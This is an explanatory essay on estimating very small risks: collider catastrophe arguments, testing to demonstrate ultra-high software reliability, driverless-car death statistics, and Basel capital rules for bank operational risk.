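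Still, the arguments about charge and white dwarfs both assume that cosmic rays would produce the same black holes as the LHC, and Giddings and Mangano worked out both. Mangano and four others also wrote CERN's safety review, which relied on this work. An outside team that repeated the calculations from scratch would reduce the chance of a shared mistake more than another argument from the same two people.

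### If the argument fails

The hardest number to estimate is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what it is, so they ask how low it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the world population was then about 6.5 billion, the risk of catastrophe must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X|not A) must be below about 0.15%. They consider it overly bold to assume such a low value without a substantive argument.

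Some readers were unconvinced. One of the comments under *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009), a post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, introduced the "pencilet", a particle that turns the universe into pencil if someone drops a pencil fast enough. The commenter gave physicists a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong about pencilets, and pencilets a 1 in 10 chance of being real in that case. He concluded that dropping a pencil would cause millions of expected deaths. (His figures actually give 60,000, so his argument contains a calculation error.)

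Ord and colleagues expected this objection and replied that nobody knows of a way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. That reply covers ordinary pencils but not one with an invented mechanism. The better reply is that the 1 in 10 figure is absurd, because finding a mistake in a proof that pencilets don't exist would leave them as implausible as they were before anyone wrote the proof. Jaffe and colleagues similarly wrote that the assumptions that defeat the cosmic-ray bounds would not make dangerous strangelets at RHIC more likely.

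P(X|not A) is therefore a judgement about how plausible the danger is without the flawed argument, and people can give reasons for it. For example, strange matter is more plausible than pencilets because physicists had proposed it years earlier for reasons unrelated to collider safety. But a disaster requires all four of Jaffe and colleagues' conditions. If each has a 1 in 10 chance, given that the ones before it hold, the chance of all four is 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%, which is well below 0.15%. One in ten seems high for conditions that specialists considered unlikely, though a basic error about quarks could affect several at once.

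This, combined with a 1 in 10,000 chance that the argument is flawed, gives a risk of 1 in 100 million, or 65 expected deaths. That is within the limit of 1,000 that Ord and colleagues used as an illustration, but some people would find it far too high.

### How small a risk is acceptable

A similar question arose in the 1940s, when some scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to a 1959 interview, the physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, but calculations put it slightly lower. Kent could not see how a meaningful calculation could have produced that figure. The project's scientists had concluded from well-established physics that they should not expect such a chain reaction, and gave no probability. Hans Bethe, who had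 worked on the problem, told Kent through a colleague that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too large.

Kent found that the RHIC reports handled the significance of small risks little better. In the first version of their report, Jaffe and colleagues wrote that bounds of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 on the risk of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised such remarks, they removed them. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought renewed government approval for the experiment based on the revised report.

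In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed how the confusion arose. If RHIC were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 of them on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would have been e^(−10,000), which is practically zero. But if RHIC had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making one, the expected number on the Moon would be only one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. The Moon's existence therefore rules out near-certain disaster but is only weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, a 95% upper bound on the risk would be 3 in 10,000.

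Kent judged the bounds by expected deaths. Over RHIC's planned ten years, Dar and colleagues' bound came to 2 in 100 million, which for a population of 6 billion means up to 120 expected deaths. He argued that the government would never have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. This was a weak objection, since regulators routinely weigh the probability of an accident against the number of people it would kill. A fairer reply would have been that 120 is a worst case and that the best estimate may be zero.

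British guidelines for nuclear waste called for reducing the risk to below one in a million per year, for accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people. Applying the same standard to the whole population, Kent arrived at a limit of about one in 10^15 per year, and one in 10^22 if future generations count equally. He discusses several objections, including that physics may lead to discoveries that save lives and that limits this strict might stop many other activities. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven suggested accepting any risk smaller than that of human extinction from an asteroid, roughly one in a billion per year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year would get little sympathy for pointing out that natural causes kill many more.

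His limit has another difficulty. Under the formula for argument failure, a safety argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed can meet a limit of 1 in 10^15 only if P(X|not A) is below 1 in 10^12. No cosmic-ray data can establish that, so the decision would still depend on how implausible people consider the danger.

Kent's practical proposals don't depend on his exact limit. He wanted society to agree on acceptable risks well before an experiment, involve experts with no stake in the experiment, and consider running small experiments before the full one. Ord and colleagues suggested that one team try to show that an experiment is dangerous while another tries to estimate its risk objectively.

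### What running the LHC can show

The Earth has survived more than fifteen years of proton collisions at the LHC. This is very weak evidence about whether the risk was one in a billion or one in a million, because survival was almost certain in both cases. Even a 10% risk would have left a 90% chance of survival, and only survivors can look at the record. Some of the feared disasters would also be slow. Giddings and Mangano calculated that, in a world with two extra dimensions, even the fastest-growing black hole would take tens of thousands of years to consume the Earth.

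However, running a collider can test the assumptions behind a safety argument. Ellis and colleagues compared a collision between heavy nuclei to a furnace at more than a trillion degrees, in which a strangelet is about as likely to form as an ice cube. They predicted that the first thousand such collisions at the LHC would be enough for an initial test of this model. If the results had contradicted the model, physicists could have stopped and reconsidered after a tiny fraction of the planned collisions.

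RHIC had already provided a test of this kind, on whether iron and lead nuclei can be treated alike. For lead collisions at the LHC, Dar and colleagues' method bounded the risk at roughly 1 in 10,000 per year, about 53,000 times weaker than the bound for RHIC, and they advised finding a better one. The bound would be about 10^11 times stronger if collisions between iron nuclei, which are far more common in cosmic rays, made strangelets as readily as lead collisions do. RHIC later collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size. Ellis and colleagues reported that the furnace model described the results as well as it did for gold, which supports treating iron and lead alike.

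A more powerful machine needs a new analysis, because fewer cosmic rays reach its energy. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, reworked the black hole argument for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy. They recalculated how many black holes the Earth would capture and considered new ways they might form in nature. They ruled out stable black holes that carry an electric charge.

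## Software and driverless cars: how much testing a reliability claim needs

Physicists cannot find out by trial and error whether a collider is safe, but engineers can run a program millions of times before anyone depends on it. Testing can therefore support a reliability claim without a theory of how the program works. But the most demanding claims would take far longer to test than anyone could wait.

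Aviation has the best-known target of this kind. A critical system on an airliner should cause a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that this target is not excessive. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies roughly 100 million hours in 30 years, so a system that just meets the target has about a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in that time. If each aircraft has 100 such systems, the fleet should expect about ten catastrophes. A safety processor for urban trains had an even stricter target of less than one failure in a trillion hours.

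### Testing for a billion hours

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the aviation target takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. Running day and night, that is about 340,000 years on one system, or 340 years on a thousand copies.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met it would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. Testing ten copies at once would cut the average wait to 114,000 years. The two NASA researchers thought testers could rarely afford more than ten.

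Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result from Bayes' rule. They imagined an observer who knows only that a program has run for T hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that the program will run for another t hours without failing is T/(T + t). After 1,000 hours of successful testing, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 1% chance of failing on its next ten-hour flight. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it would need a billion hours of testing without a failure.

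The testing time needed depends on how often a system responds. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing one flight takes about as long as the flight. If a system handles only one input a month, and testers can check a response in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 days of testing could be enough for their target. They consider this optimistic, because slower systems usually need longer to work out each response and someone has to check whether it was correct.

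Simulation has since become much cheaper. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that engineers can now simulate very long tests. The main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the software that checks the answers detects every failure.

### Ways to claim more than the tests show

Engineers normally repair the faults they find, so a finished program should be better than its test record. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the improvement so far. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program from an earlier experiment. The program's failure rate per input had fallen from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet their target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years of running to appear. For five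 other programs, the last fault that needed repair to meet the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Testing first finds the faults that often cause failures and leaves those that rarely do. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and nobody can put a limit in advance on the harm that fault might do.

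Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority result. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is one system failure in about 90 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the chance of a system failure in any hour could be as high as 1%.

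The assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently is hard to defend, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each, and versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Independence is also hard to test in very reliable programs. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours, which is 1,000 times as often as independence predicts. A test lasting 100 years would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure.

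A company might instead point to its record. Suppose a development method has produced n systems and all of them met their target. Littlewood and Strigini say that an observer with no other information should put the chance that the next system will also meet its target at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of a miss is still 8%. This estimate is probably too optimistic, since the new system may differ from the old ones and few companies know whether their earlier systems met such targets.

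### Certification by development process

The committee that wrote DO-178, the guidelines for aircraft software, considered setting a maximum probability of software errors but decided against it because no available method could estimate such a probability with enough confidence. The guidelines instead describe good practice in developing and documenting software. Littlewood and Strigini describe the billion-hour target as excluding software faults.

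In their summary of this position, regulators require a very low failure probability, but "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". Some people called this a caricature. By 2011, others were using the two researchers' own argument to defend DO-178, reasoning that if nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours, regulators are right not to ask for proof of it.

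Some engineers also think that putting probabilities on design faults invites self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini reply that people who disagree about which practices work best are disagreeing about how often the resulting systems fail, so they cannot avoid probability. They were disappointed that after twenty years there was still little hard evidence on how well the recommended practices worked. For example, nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" of a program turned out to be false.

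Following good-practice guidelines very likely prevents many software failures, but it does not show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours. If regulators insisted on seeing that demonstrated, they could approve almost no complex software. A regulator who approves a program because its developers followed the guidelines is making a judgement about acceptable risk.

Designers can also make a system depend less on its software. The Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain has a computer-based protection system and a simpler backup that does not use software. The computer was originally supposed to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because the backup was more reliable than the plan had assumed. Regulators licensed the reactor on that basis, and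 extensive testing later supported the weaker claim. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) describe the case and note that nobody had said how confident the regulators needed to be.

### How doubt limits a claim

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) argued in *Confidence* that assessors should put a number on their confidence in a claim. Bishop and colleagues, including all three, later worked out what such a number implies. They had seen engineers reason roughly like this: "I am 99% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 100,000, so I can safely treat it as 1 in 1,000."

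Suppose an assessor is confident that a system's probability of failure on each demand is at most y, but leaves a probability x that it is higher. Nothing else is known. In the worst case, the failure probability is exactly y if the claim is true, and the system always fails if the claim is false. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

y × (1 − x) + 1 × x = x + y − xy

If y is 1 in 10,000 and x is 1%, the result is 0.0101, or about 1 in 100. Nearly all of this figure comes from the doubt, x. The formula for argument failure in the collider debate has the same structure, with the chance of catastrophe set to 1 if the argument is wrong.

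The engineers' reasoning therefore falls short by a factor of ten. Someone who is 99% confident of 1 in 100,000 can guarantee only about 1 in 100. An assessor would need to be 99.91% confident of 1 in 10,000 to guarantee 1 in 1,000. The evidence on calibration suggests that few people can justify such confidence by judgement alone.

The bound is so high because it allows for a system that always fails, and a single successful test rules that out. Bishop and colleagues give the example of an assessor who is 99% confident that the failure probability is at most 1 in 2,000. The guaranteed bound falls from about 1 in 95 before testing to 1 in 330 after one success, 1 in 1,170 after ten and 1 in 1,860 after a hundred. Testing removes the worst possibilities quickly, but the bound never falls below 1 in 2,000, because the assessor has expressed no belief about lower failure probabilities.

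### Taking the worst prior

This method is called conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which states how likely the assessor considers every possible failure rate before testing. Few people can honestly provide one. In the conservative method, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. Of all the priors that fit those beliefs, the calculation uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

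*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* uses the example of an assessor who is 75% confident that a program fails on at most 1 in 100,000 demands and wants to show that it fails on at most 1 in 10,000. The worst prior puts the 75% at exactly 1 in 100,000, because a better program would pass the tests more easily. It puts the other 25% just above 1 in 10,000, because a much worse program would soon fail and give itself away. If the tests are independent, confidence after n successes is

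0.75 × (1 − 0.00001)^n / [0.75 × (1 − 0.00001)^n + 0.25 × (1 − 0.0001)^n]

This rises steadily and passes 99% after about 39,000 tests.

The method is only as conservative as the beliefs that go into it. If the initial 75% is unjustified, so is the result. The worst prior also depends on the question, so a prior that is cautious for one safety claim may be too optimistic for another.

### When passing tests lowers confidence

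Now suppose the assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that the tests are correlated, so that one success makes the next more likely. The tests might all be too easy, or the checking software might miss failures. In the worst case, the program is not good enough but passes every test after the first. The 25% in the formula then splits into 20% for a bad program with independent tests and 5% for a bad program with tests that reveal nothing:

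0.20 × (1 − 0.0001)^n + 0.05 × (1 − 0.0001)

The second term does not shrink as n grows. The table shows the assessor's confidence that the program fails on at most 1 in 10,000 demands.

| Tests without a failure | Tests certainly independent | 5% chance of correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 36,000 | 98.7% | 90% |
| 100,000 | 99.996% | 85% |
| 200,000 | above 99.9999% | 67% |
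| 500,000 | above 99.9999% | 9% |

Confidence peaks at about 90% and then falls. After about 161,000 successes it is back at 75%, no higher than before testing. A program that fails once in 100,000 demands should fail about five times in 500,000 tests, so if it never fails, the assessor has reason to suspect the tests.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found the same rise and fall for three assessors with different, fully specified beliefs about the failure rate. They proved that if an assessor allows any chance of positive correlation, worst-case confidence tends to zero.

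This seems perverse, and it depends on the assessor's beliefs. The example leaves out the possibility that the program has no faults. If the initial 75% referred to a program that never fails, confidence would rise towards 94% and stay there, because a perfect program would also pass every test. A nuclear shutdown system may be simple enough for an assessor to believe it has no faults, but driving software is not.

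A few isolated failures can leave an assessor more confident than a perfect record, because they show that the tests can detect a failure. Engineers can get some of the same reassurance by planting faults in a copy of the program and checking that the tests find them. After 100,000 successful tests, this check would be more useful than another 100,000 tests of the same kind.

### Testing after a repair

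When a test finds a failure, engineers usually repair the fault and start counting again from zero. This ignores evidence that the program was less reliable than they thought. In 1997 Littlewood and Wright showed that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the repair changed nothing.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, November 2025) combines that rule with conservative Bayesian inference. In one example, the goal is a 99% chance that a program will handle its next 46 demands correctly. The table gives the total number of tests required, first with a prior that treats every failure probability as equally likely, and then with the worst prior that agrees with it at only two failure probabilities, 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000.

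| Failures during testing | Full prior | Worst prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

An engineer who repaired the fault and started again would stop after another 4,602 successes. If the failure came early, that is about half the total required under the full prior and less than a tenth of that required under the worst one. Salako and Muhammad found that, with some sets of beliefs, a program that fails once cannot reach the goal however many tests it passes afterwards.

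Assuming that a repair achieves nothing is harsh, since most repairs presumably work. It is still a reasonable starting point for a safety claim, because the engineer who made the repair also thought the program was correct before it failed. The numbers depend heavily on the prior, which gives a 99.99% chance that the program fails on more than 1 in 10,000 demands. An assessor with good evidence about the program would start from a more favourable prior.

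### Driverless cars and 275 million miles

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the rule of three to driverless cars. Dividing 3 by the 2013 American traffic death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives about 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no more deadly than human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the distance.

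Passing that test would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. To estimate their death rate to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths. That would take 8.8 billion miles if the cars were as safe as human drivers, and more if they were safer.

Companies have since put far more than 100 cars on the road. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 56.7 million miles without a human at the wheel by the end of January 2025. Its researchers compared those miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure ran from 39% to 99%. By the end of September 2025, the total was 127 million miles, and the company reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or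 deaths.

The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims instead of crash reports. Over 25.3 million miles, it found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer claims for bodily injury and 88% fewer for property damage than human drivers. Neither comparison is independent of Waymo. The company also chooses where its cars drive, and researchers have to estimate how many minor crashes human drivers never report. But only a very large bias could produce reductions of this size, so the evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer common injuries is strong.

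### Deaths and software updates

Deaths are so much rarer that the same miles provide little information about them. The table shows what a record with no deaths would establish.

| Miles without a death | Deaths expected at the 2013 human rate | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million | 0.6 | 5.3 |
| 127 million | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 275 million | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| 1 billion | 10.9 | 0.3 |

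Even with no deaths in 127 million miles, the true death rate could be more than twice the human one. At least two people had died in crashes involving Waymo's cars, although in both cases another vehicle ran into the Waymo. Two deaths in 127 million miles give a 95% interval of 0.2 to 5.7 deaths per 100 million miles, which includes the human rate. Counting only deaths that the software caused would be unfair to human drivers, because their rate includes deaths that were someone else's fault. The national rate also includes driving on country roads and motorways, where conditions differ from those of a city taxi service.

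Injury data are still relevant to deaths, since a car that avoids most serious crashes should avoid many fatal ones. Waiting for direct proof also does harm, because human drivers kill people in the meantime. But software may cause different kinds of fatal crashes from those it prevents. It doesn't get drunk or fall asleep, which prevents many deaths, but it might misread an unusual object at high speed. A record of ordinary city driving could contain very few such cases.

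The calculation of 275 million miles also treats every mile as an independent test of the same driver. But the cars in a fleet run the same software, so they share its mistakes. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and the software wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo changed the software. Two human drivers might have made the same mistake, but that would not have meant that every other driver in the city was likely to make it.

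A software update makes the problem worse because some of the recorded miles were driven on an older version. Strictly, the new version would need its own 275 million miles. A less strict approach treats each update as another product of the same development method and applies Littlewood and Strigini's formula. If 50 updates have introduced no deadly fault, the chance that the next one will is about 1 in 52, which is a substantial risk for a company that updates its software every few weeks.

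Releasing an update to a small part of the fleet first limits the damage if the update is faulty. Suppose 100,000 cars each drive 200 miles a day, and an update causes one death per 10 million miles. If every car had the update, it would cause about two deaths a day, or 14 in total if the company took a week to identify the cause and withdraw it. A release to 1% of the cars would reduce that to an average of 0.14 deaths in a week. But the first death would then take an average of 50 days to occur, so a two-week trial would probably end without one. To catch such a fault sooner, engineers have to look for more common warning signs, such as hard braking and minor collisions, which the fault may not produce.

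## Bank capital: a 99.9% standard set with a few years of data

International banking rules have required banks to estimate their worst loss in a thousand years, even though a bank has only the years for which it kept records, often fewer than ten. Unlike software engineers, who can run more tests, banks can't quickly gather stronger evidence.

A bank's capital is roughly the value of its assets minus its debts. Losses reduce capital first, so depositors and other lenders lose money only if losses exceed capital. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, agrees on minimum capital levels, which national regulators then write into law. Under Basel II, its second set of rules, published in 2004, capital should cover a year's losses with 99.9% confidence.

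Under the 99.9% standard, a bank is expected to lose more than its capital once in a thousand years on average, according to the Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005). The committee acknowledged that this might seem high. It chose the level partly because some of what counts as capital absorbs losses poorly, and partly to protect against errors in banks' estimates and other weaknesses of the model. The 99.9% therefore includes a safety margin, but the committee did not specify in the note how large the margin is or what size of error it should cover.

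### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Value at risk at 99.9% confidence is the 99.9% quantile of a year's losses, the smallest amount that losses have at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding. It does not measure how large the losses beyond that amount are, but expected shortfall does, because it is the average loss in the worst 0.1% of years.

Suppose a bank's only risk is a promise to pay a client $10 billion if a certain disaster happens, and the chance of that is 1 in 2,000 per year. The bank's 99.9% value at risk is zero, because it loses nothing in 99.95% of years. Its expected shortfall is $5 billion, because it has to pay in half of the worst 0.1% of years. A bank that had to hold capital only against its value at risk could make this promise without holding any capital.

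Expected shortfall describes the danger better than the quantile does, but it is even harder to estimate because it depends on the whole tail beyond the quantile. If losses follow a power law with an exponent of 1 or less, expected shortfall is infinite.

For loans, the committee wrote the model itself. The bank estimates how likely each borrower is to default in an average year, and a formula converts this into a default rate for a one-in-a-thousand year. The formula assumes that a single normally distributed factor, the state of the economy, links all borrowers. If 1% of a bank's large corporate borrowers default in an average year, the formula gives about 14% for the one-in-a-thousand year. This result depends heavily on the correlation between borrowers, which the committee set from supervisors' data. Doubling the correlation would give about 30%.

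### Operational risk

Basel II also required capital against operational risk, the risk of losses from fraud, lawsuits, failed computer systems and similar causes. In 1995 a single trader's hidden bets cost Barings, a British bank, £827 million and bankrupted it. Unauthorised trades cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion in 2008.

Smaller banks could hold a fixed percentage of their income against such losses, and large ones could build their own models if their supervisor approved. The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* let the bank choose the type of model but required a result comparable to the 99.9% standard for loans. The bank had to use at least five years of its own loss records, or three when it first adopted the method. It also had to use other banks' losses, experts' scenarios and information about its own controls. The committee conceded that 99.9%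 estimates based mainly on loss records could be unreliable when the losses had a fat-tailed distribution and few had been recorded, and said that scenarios might then play a larger part.

A five-year record has only a 0.5% chance of including a one-in-a-thousand year. If a bank never loses more than its capital in those five years, the formula behind the rule of three excludes only a yearly chance of failure above 45%.

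Most banks with their own models fitted one curve to the number of losses per year and another to the size of each loss. A computer then drew a number of losses for a simulated year, drew a size for each and added them up. It repeated this many times, and the bank found the total that only 0.1% of the simulated years exceeded. Simulating a million years adds no information about the tail beyond what the few real years and the chosen curves contain, though it can make the result look well supported.

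### How many losses it takes

When a bank's losses are fat-tailed, a single loss usually accounts for most of the total in a disastrous year. The annual total exceeded in one year out of a thousand is therefore about as large as the single loss exceeded once in a thousand years. If a bank has λ losses a year, about one loss in 1,000λ is that large. A bank with ten losses a year would need a thousand years of records, or about 10,000 losses, to expect to see one.

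One such loss is far from enough to measure the quantile accurately. Shevchenko and Peters (2013), in *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II*, assumed that loss sizes follow a log-normal distribution with a fairly long tail. Estimating the 99.9% quantile of individual losses to within 10% would then take 140,986 losses. With 1,000 losses, the margin of error is larger than the quantile. For a bank with ten losses a year, they calculated that estimating the quantile of the yearly total would need about a million losses, which would take 100,000 years to collect.

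Banks can pool their records. By 2015 the largest pool held about 350,000 losses from 65 firms, but it gave only the region, type of business and type of event for each loss, so a bank could seldom tell whether another firm's huge loss was relevant to its own business. Shevchenko and Peters add that such data usually leave out companies that collapsed, a form of survivorship bias.

If nobody can observe the quantile, the remaining option is to fit a curve to the largest known losses and extend it. This has a mathematical basis in extreme value theory, which shows that for many distributions, losses above a high enough threshold approximately follow the same family of curves, whatever the smaller losses look like. Embrechts, Furrer and Kaufmann, in *Quantifying Regulatory Capital for Operational Risk*, used an earlier simulation study to show how many losses this takes. The table gives the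 smallest numbers of losses that met the study's accuracy standard for a quantile of individual losses.

| Distribution of losses | 99% quantile | 99.9% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 167 | 250 |
| Power law, exponent 2 | 250 | 667 |
| Power law, exponent 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

These numbers are far below 140,986 because they rely mostly on the assumed curve and the standard of accuracy differs. They are also a best case, in which losses are independent and nothing about the bank changes. Embrechts and colleagues point out that real losses come in clusters and that their pattern shifts with the economy, regulation and management.

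In one example, a bank has data on 287 losses. If the losses are log-normal, that is enough to estimate the 99.9% quantile. If they follow a power law with exponent 2, it is enough only for the 99% quantile, and with exponent 1 it is not enough for either. The bank therefore can't tell whether it has enough data without knowing how fat the tail is, which it has to learn from the same 287 losses.

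In *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data* (2009), Cope, Mignola and colleagues examined whether banks could meet the 99.9% standard with the data then available, their own or others'. They found many of the problems "insurmountable" and proposed changing the rules.

### What a wrong exponent costs

Suppose a bank knows that its yearly losses exceed $50 million one year in ten, and that they follow a power law from there on. To get from the 90% quantile to the 99.9% quantile, the probability has to fall by a factor of 100, so the loss grows by a factor of

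100^(1/α)

where α is the tail exponent. The last column of the table gives the real chance of failure if the bank assumes an exponent of 2 and holds $500 million.

| True tail exponent | Multiplier | 99.9% loss | Yearly chance of losing more than $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | $500 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 22 | $1.1 billion | 1 in 320 |
| 1 | 100 | $5 billion | 1 in 100 |

If the true exponent is 1, the bank has a tenth of the capital it needs to be 99.9% safe, and is only 99% safe. If regulators would have accepted 99%, the safety margin in the Basel standard is just large enough to cover this error. A bank that assumed a normal distribution would make a much larger error.

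A short record can favour the wrong exponent. Suppose a bank records 200 losses in five years, and 20 of them exceed some high threshold. If the exponent is 1, each of the 20 has a 1 in 10 chance of being more than ten times the threshold, and there is a 12% chance that none is. If the exponent is 2, each has a 1 in 100 chance, and there is an 82% chance that none is. A record with no such loss therefore favours exponent 2 by almost 7 to 1, even if the true exponent is 1. About one in eight banks with exponent 1 will have such a record, and their models will produce the lowest capital requirements.

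When the huge loss happens, the estimate jumps, and the bank has to find more capital just after losing a great deal of it.

Real loss data leave about as much room for error. Ames, Schuermann and Scott (2015), in *Bank Capital for Operational Risk*, fitted a log-normal curve to one type of loss at an unnamed American bank. Many versions of the curve fitted almost equally well, but they implied capital of $500 million, $1 billion or $5 billion. Statisticians often remove extreme values that make a model unstable, but for operational risk those values may be the most informative. Shevchenko and Peters reproduce figures for American banks from 1999 to 2004 in which one category accounted for 0.4% of losses by number and 67% of the money lost.

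Ames and colleagues note that a bank with few large losses may have been good or just lucky, and that its own records cannot settle which. American regulators distrusted expert judgement, because banks could use it to argue for less capital, so they tied the models closely to past losses. A large fine for one bank then raised the capital that models required at others, including banks that had never been in the business concerned. Better controls, meanwhile, earned a bank no reduction. (A bank that would have benefited from looser rules had a consulting relationship with Scott, which supported his part in the work.)

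### Twenty-five standard deviations

Share prices provide thousands of daily observations, so estimates of market risk should be much better. In August 2007, funds that traded shares by computer model suffered sudden losses. Khandani and Lo report that some of the most consistently profitable were down 5% to 30% for the month. David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, said the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) report in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* that the bank's flagship fund of this kind had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year.

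Under a normal distribution, a loss of that size should occur on one trading day in about 10^135 years, and the universe is only about 10^10 years old. Viniar may only have meant that the moves were enormous by recent standards, but if anyone at the bank was calculating the odds with a normal distribution, those days were overwhelming evidence against it. Taleb compares this to measuring a table with a ruler you don't trust, when you may learn more about the ruler than the table.

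A fatter tail makes the event far more likely. Under a t-distribution with the same standard deviation and a tail exponent of 3, a loss of 25 standard deviations should occur about once in 300 years. Several in a row would still be extremely unlikely if days were independent, but turbulent days in markets cluster together, and a standard deviation measured in a calm period is soon out of date.

The number of standard deviations also depends on how volatility is measured. *WARNING* (2010), a paper on the limits of mathematical finance, looks at a similar trading strategy that lost about 25% in three days that month. It puts the loss at seven standard deviations, based on the strategy's volatility in 2006. Even that should happen only once in 6.4 billion years under a normal distribution.

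In January 2015, Viniar's successor called a jump in the Swiss franc "something like a 20-plus standard deviation move". Business Standard's *Fat-tailed statements* described this claim as "daft". Switzerland's central bank had capped the franc's value against the euro for more than three years, then removed the cap without warning. The data from those years were calm because of the cap, and no statistic calculated from them could include the chance that the cap would end.

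A bank can limit its estimated risk without choosing a distribution. Whatever the shape, the chance of a loss more than k standard deviations above the average is at most 1/(1 + k²). At 25 standard deviations that is 1 in 626, so the bound allows a daily loss of that size every two or three years of trading. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) similarly applies an inequality to share prices to limit the probability of a crash when several models compete. To guarantee 99.9% this way, a bank would need enough capital to cover about 32 standard deviations, roughly ten times the 3.1 needed under a normal distribution. The guarantee also fails if the true standard deviation is larger than the measured one, or infinite, as it is for a power law with an exponent of 2 or less.

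### The end of the internal models

In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed in *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* to abolish internal models for operational risk, arguing that the models were inherently complex and that banks built them in too many different ways. Results were hard to compare, which had eroded confidence in banks' reported capital. This was at least partly because data were scarce, although the committee did not say that a 99.9% loss is impossible to estimate. When the data fit estimates of $500 million and $5 billion about equally well, banks that make different reasonable choices will get very different results.

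The final version followed in December 2017. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* starts from a measure of the bank's size based mainly on its income, averaged over three years. The bank takes 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of the rest. For a bank with €35 billion, this comes to €5.37 billion. The result is then multiplied by a factor that depends on past losses:

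ln(e − 1 + (L/B)^0.8)

where B is the €5.37 billion and L is 15 times the bank's average yearly loss over ten years. If L equals B, which here means average losses of €358 million a year, the factor is 1. A bank without any losses gets a factor of 0.54.

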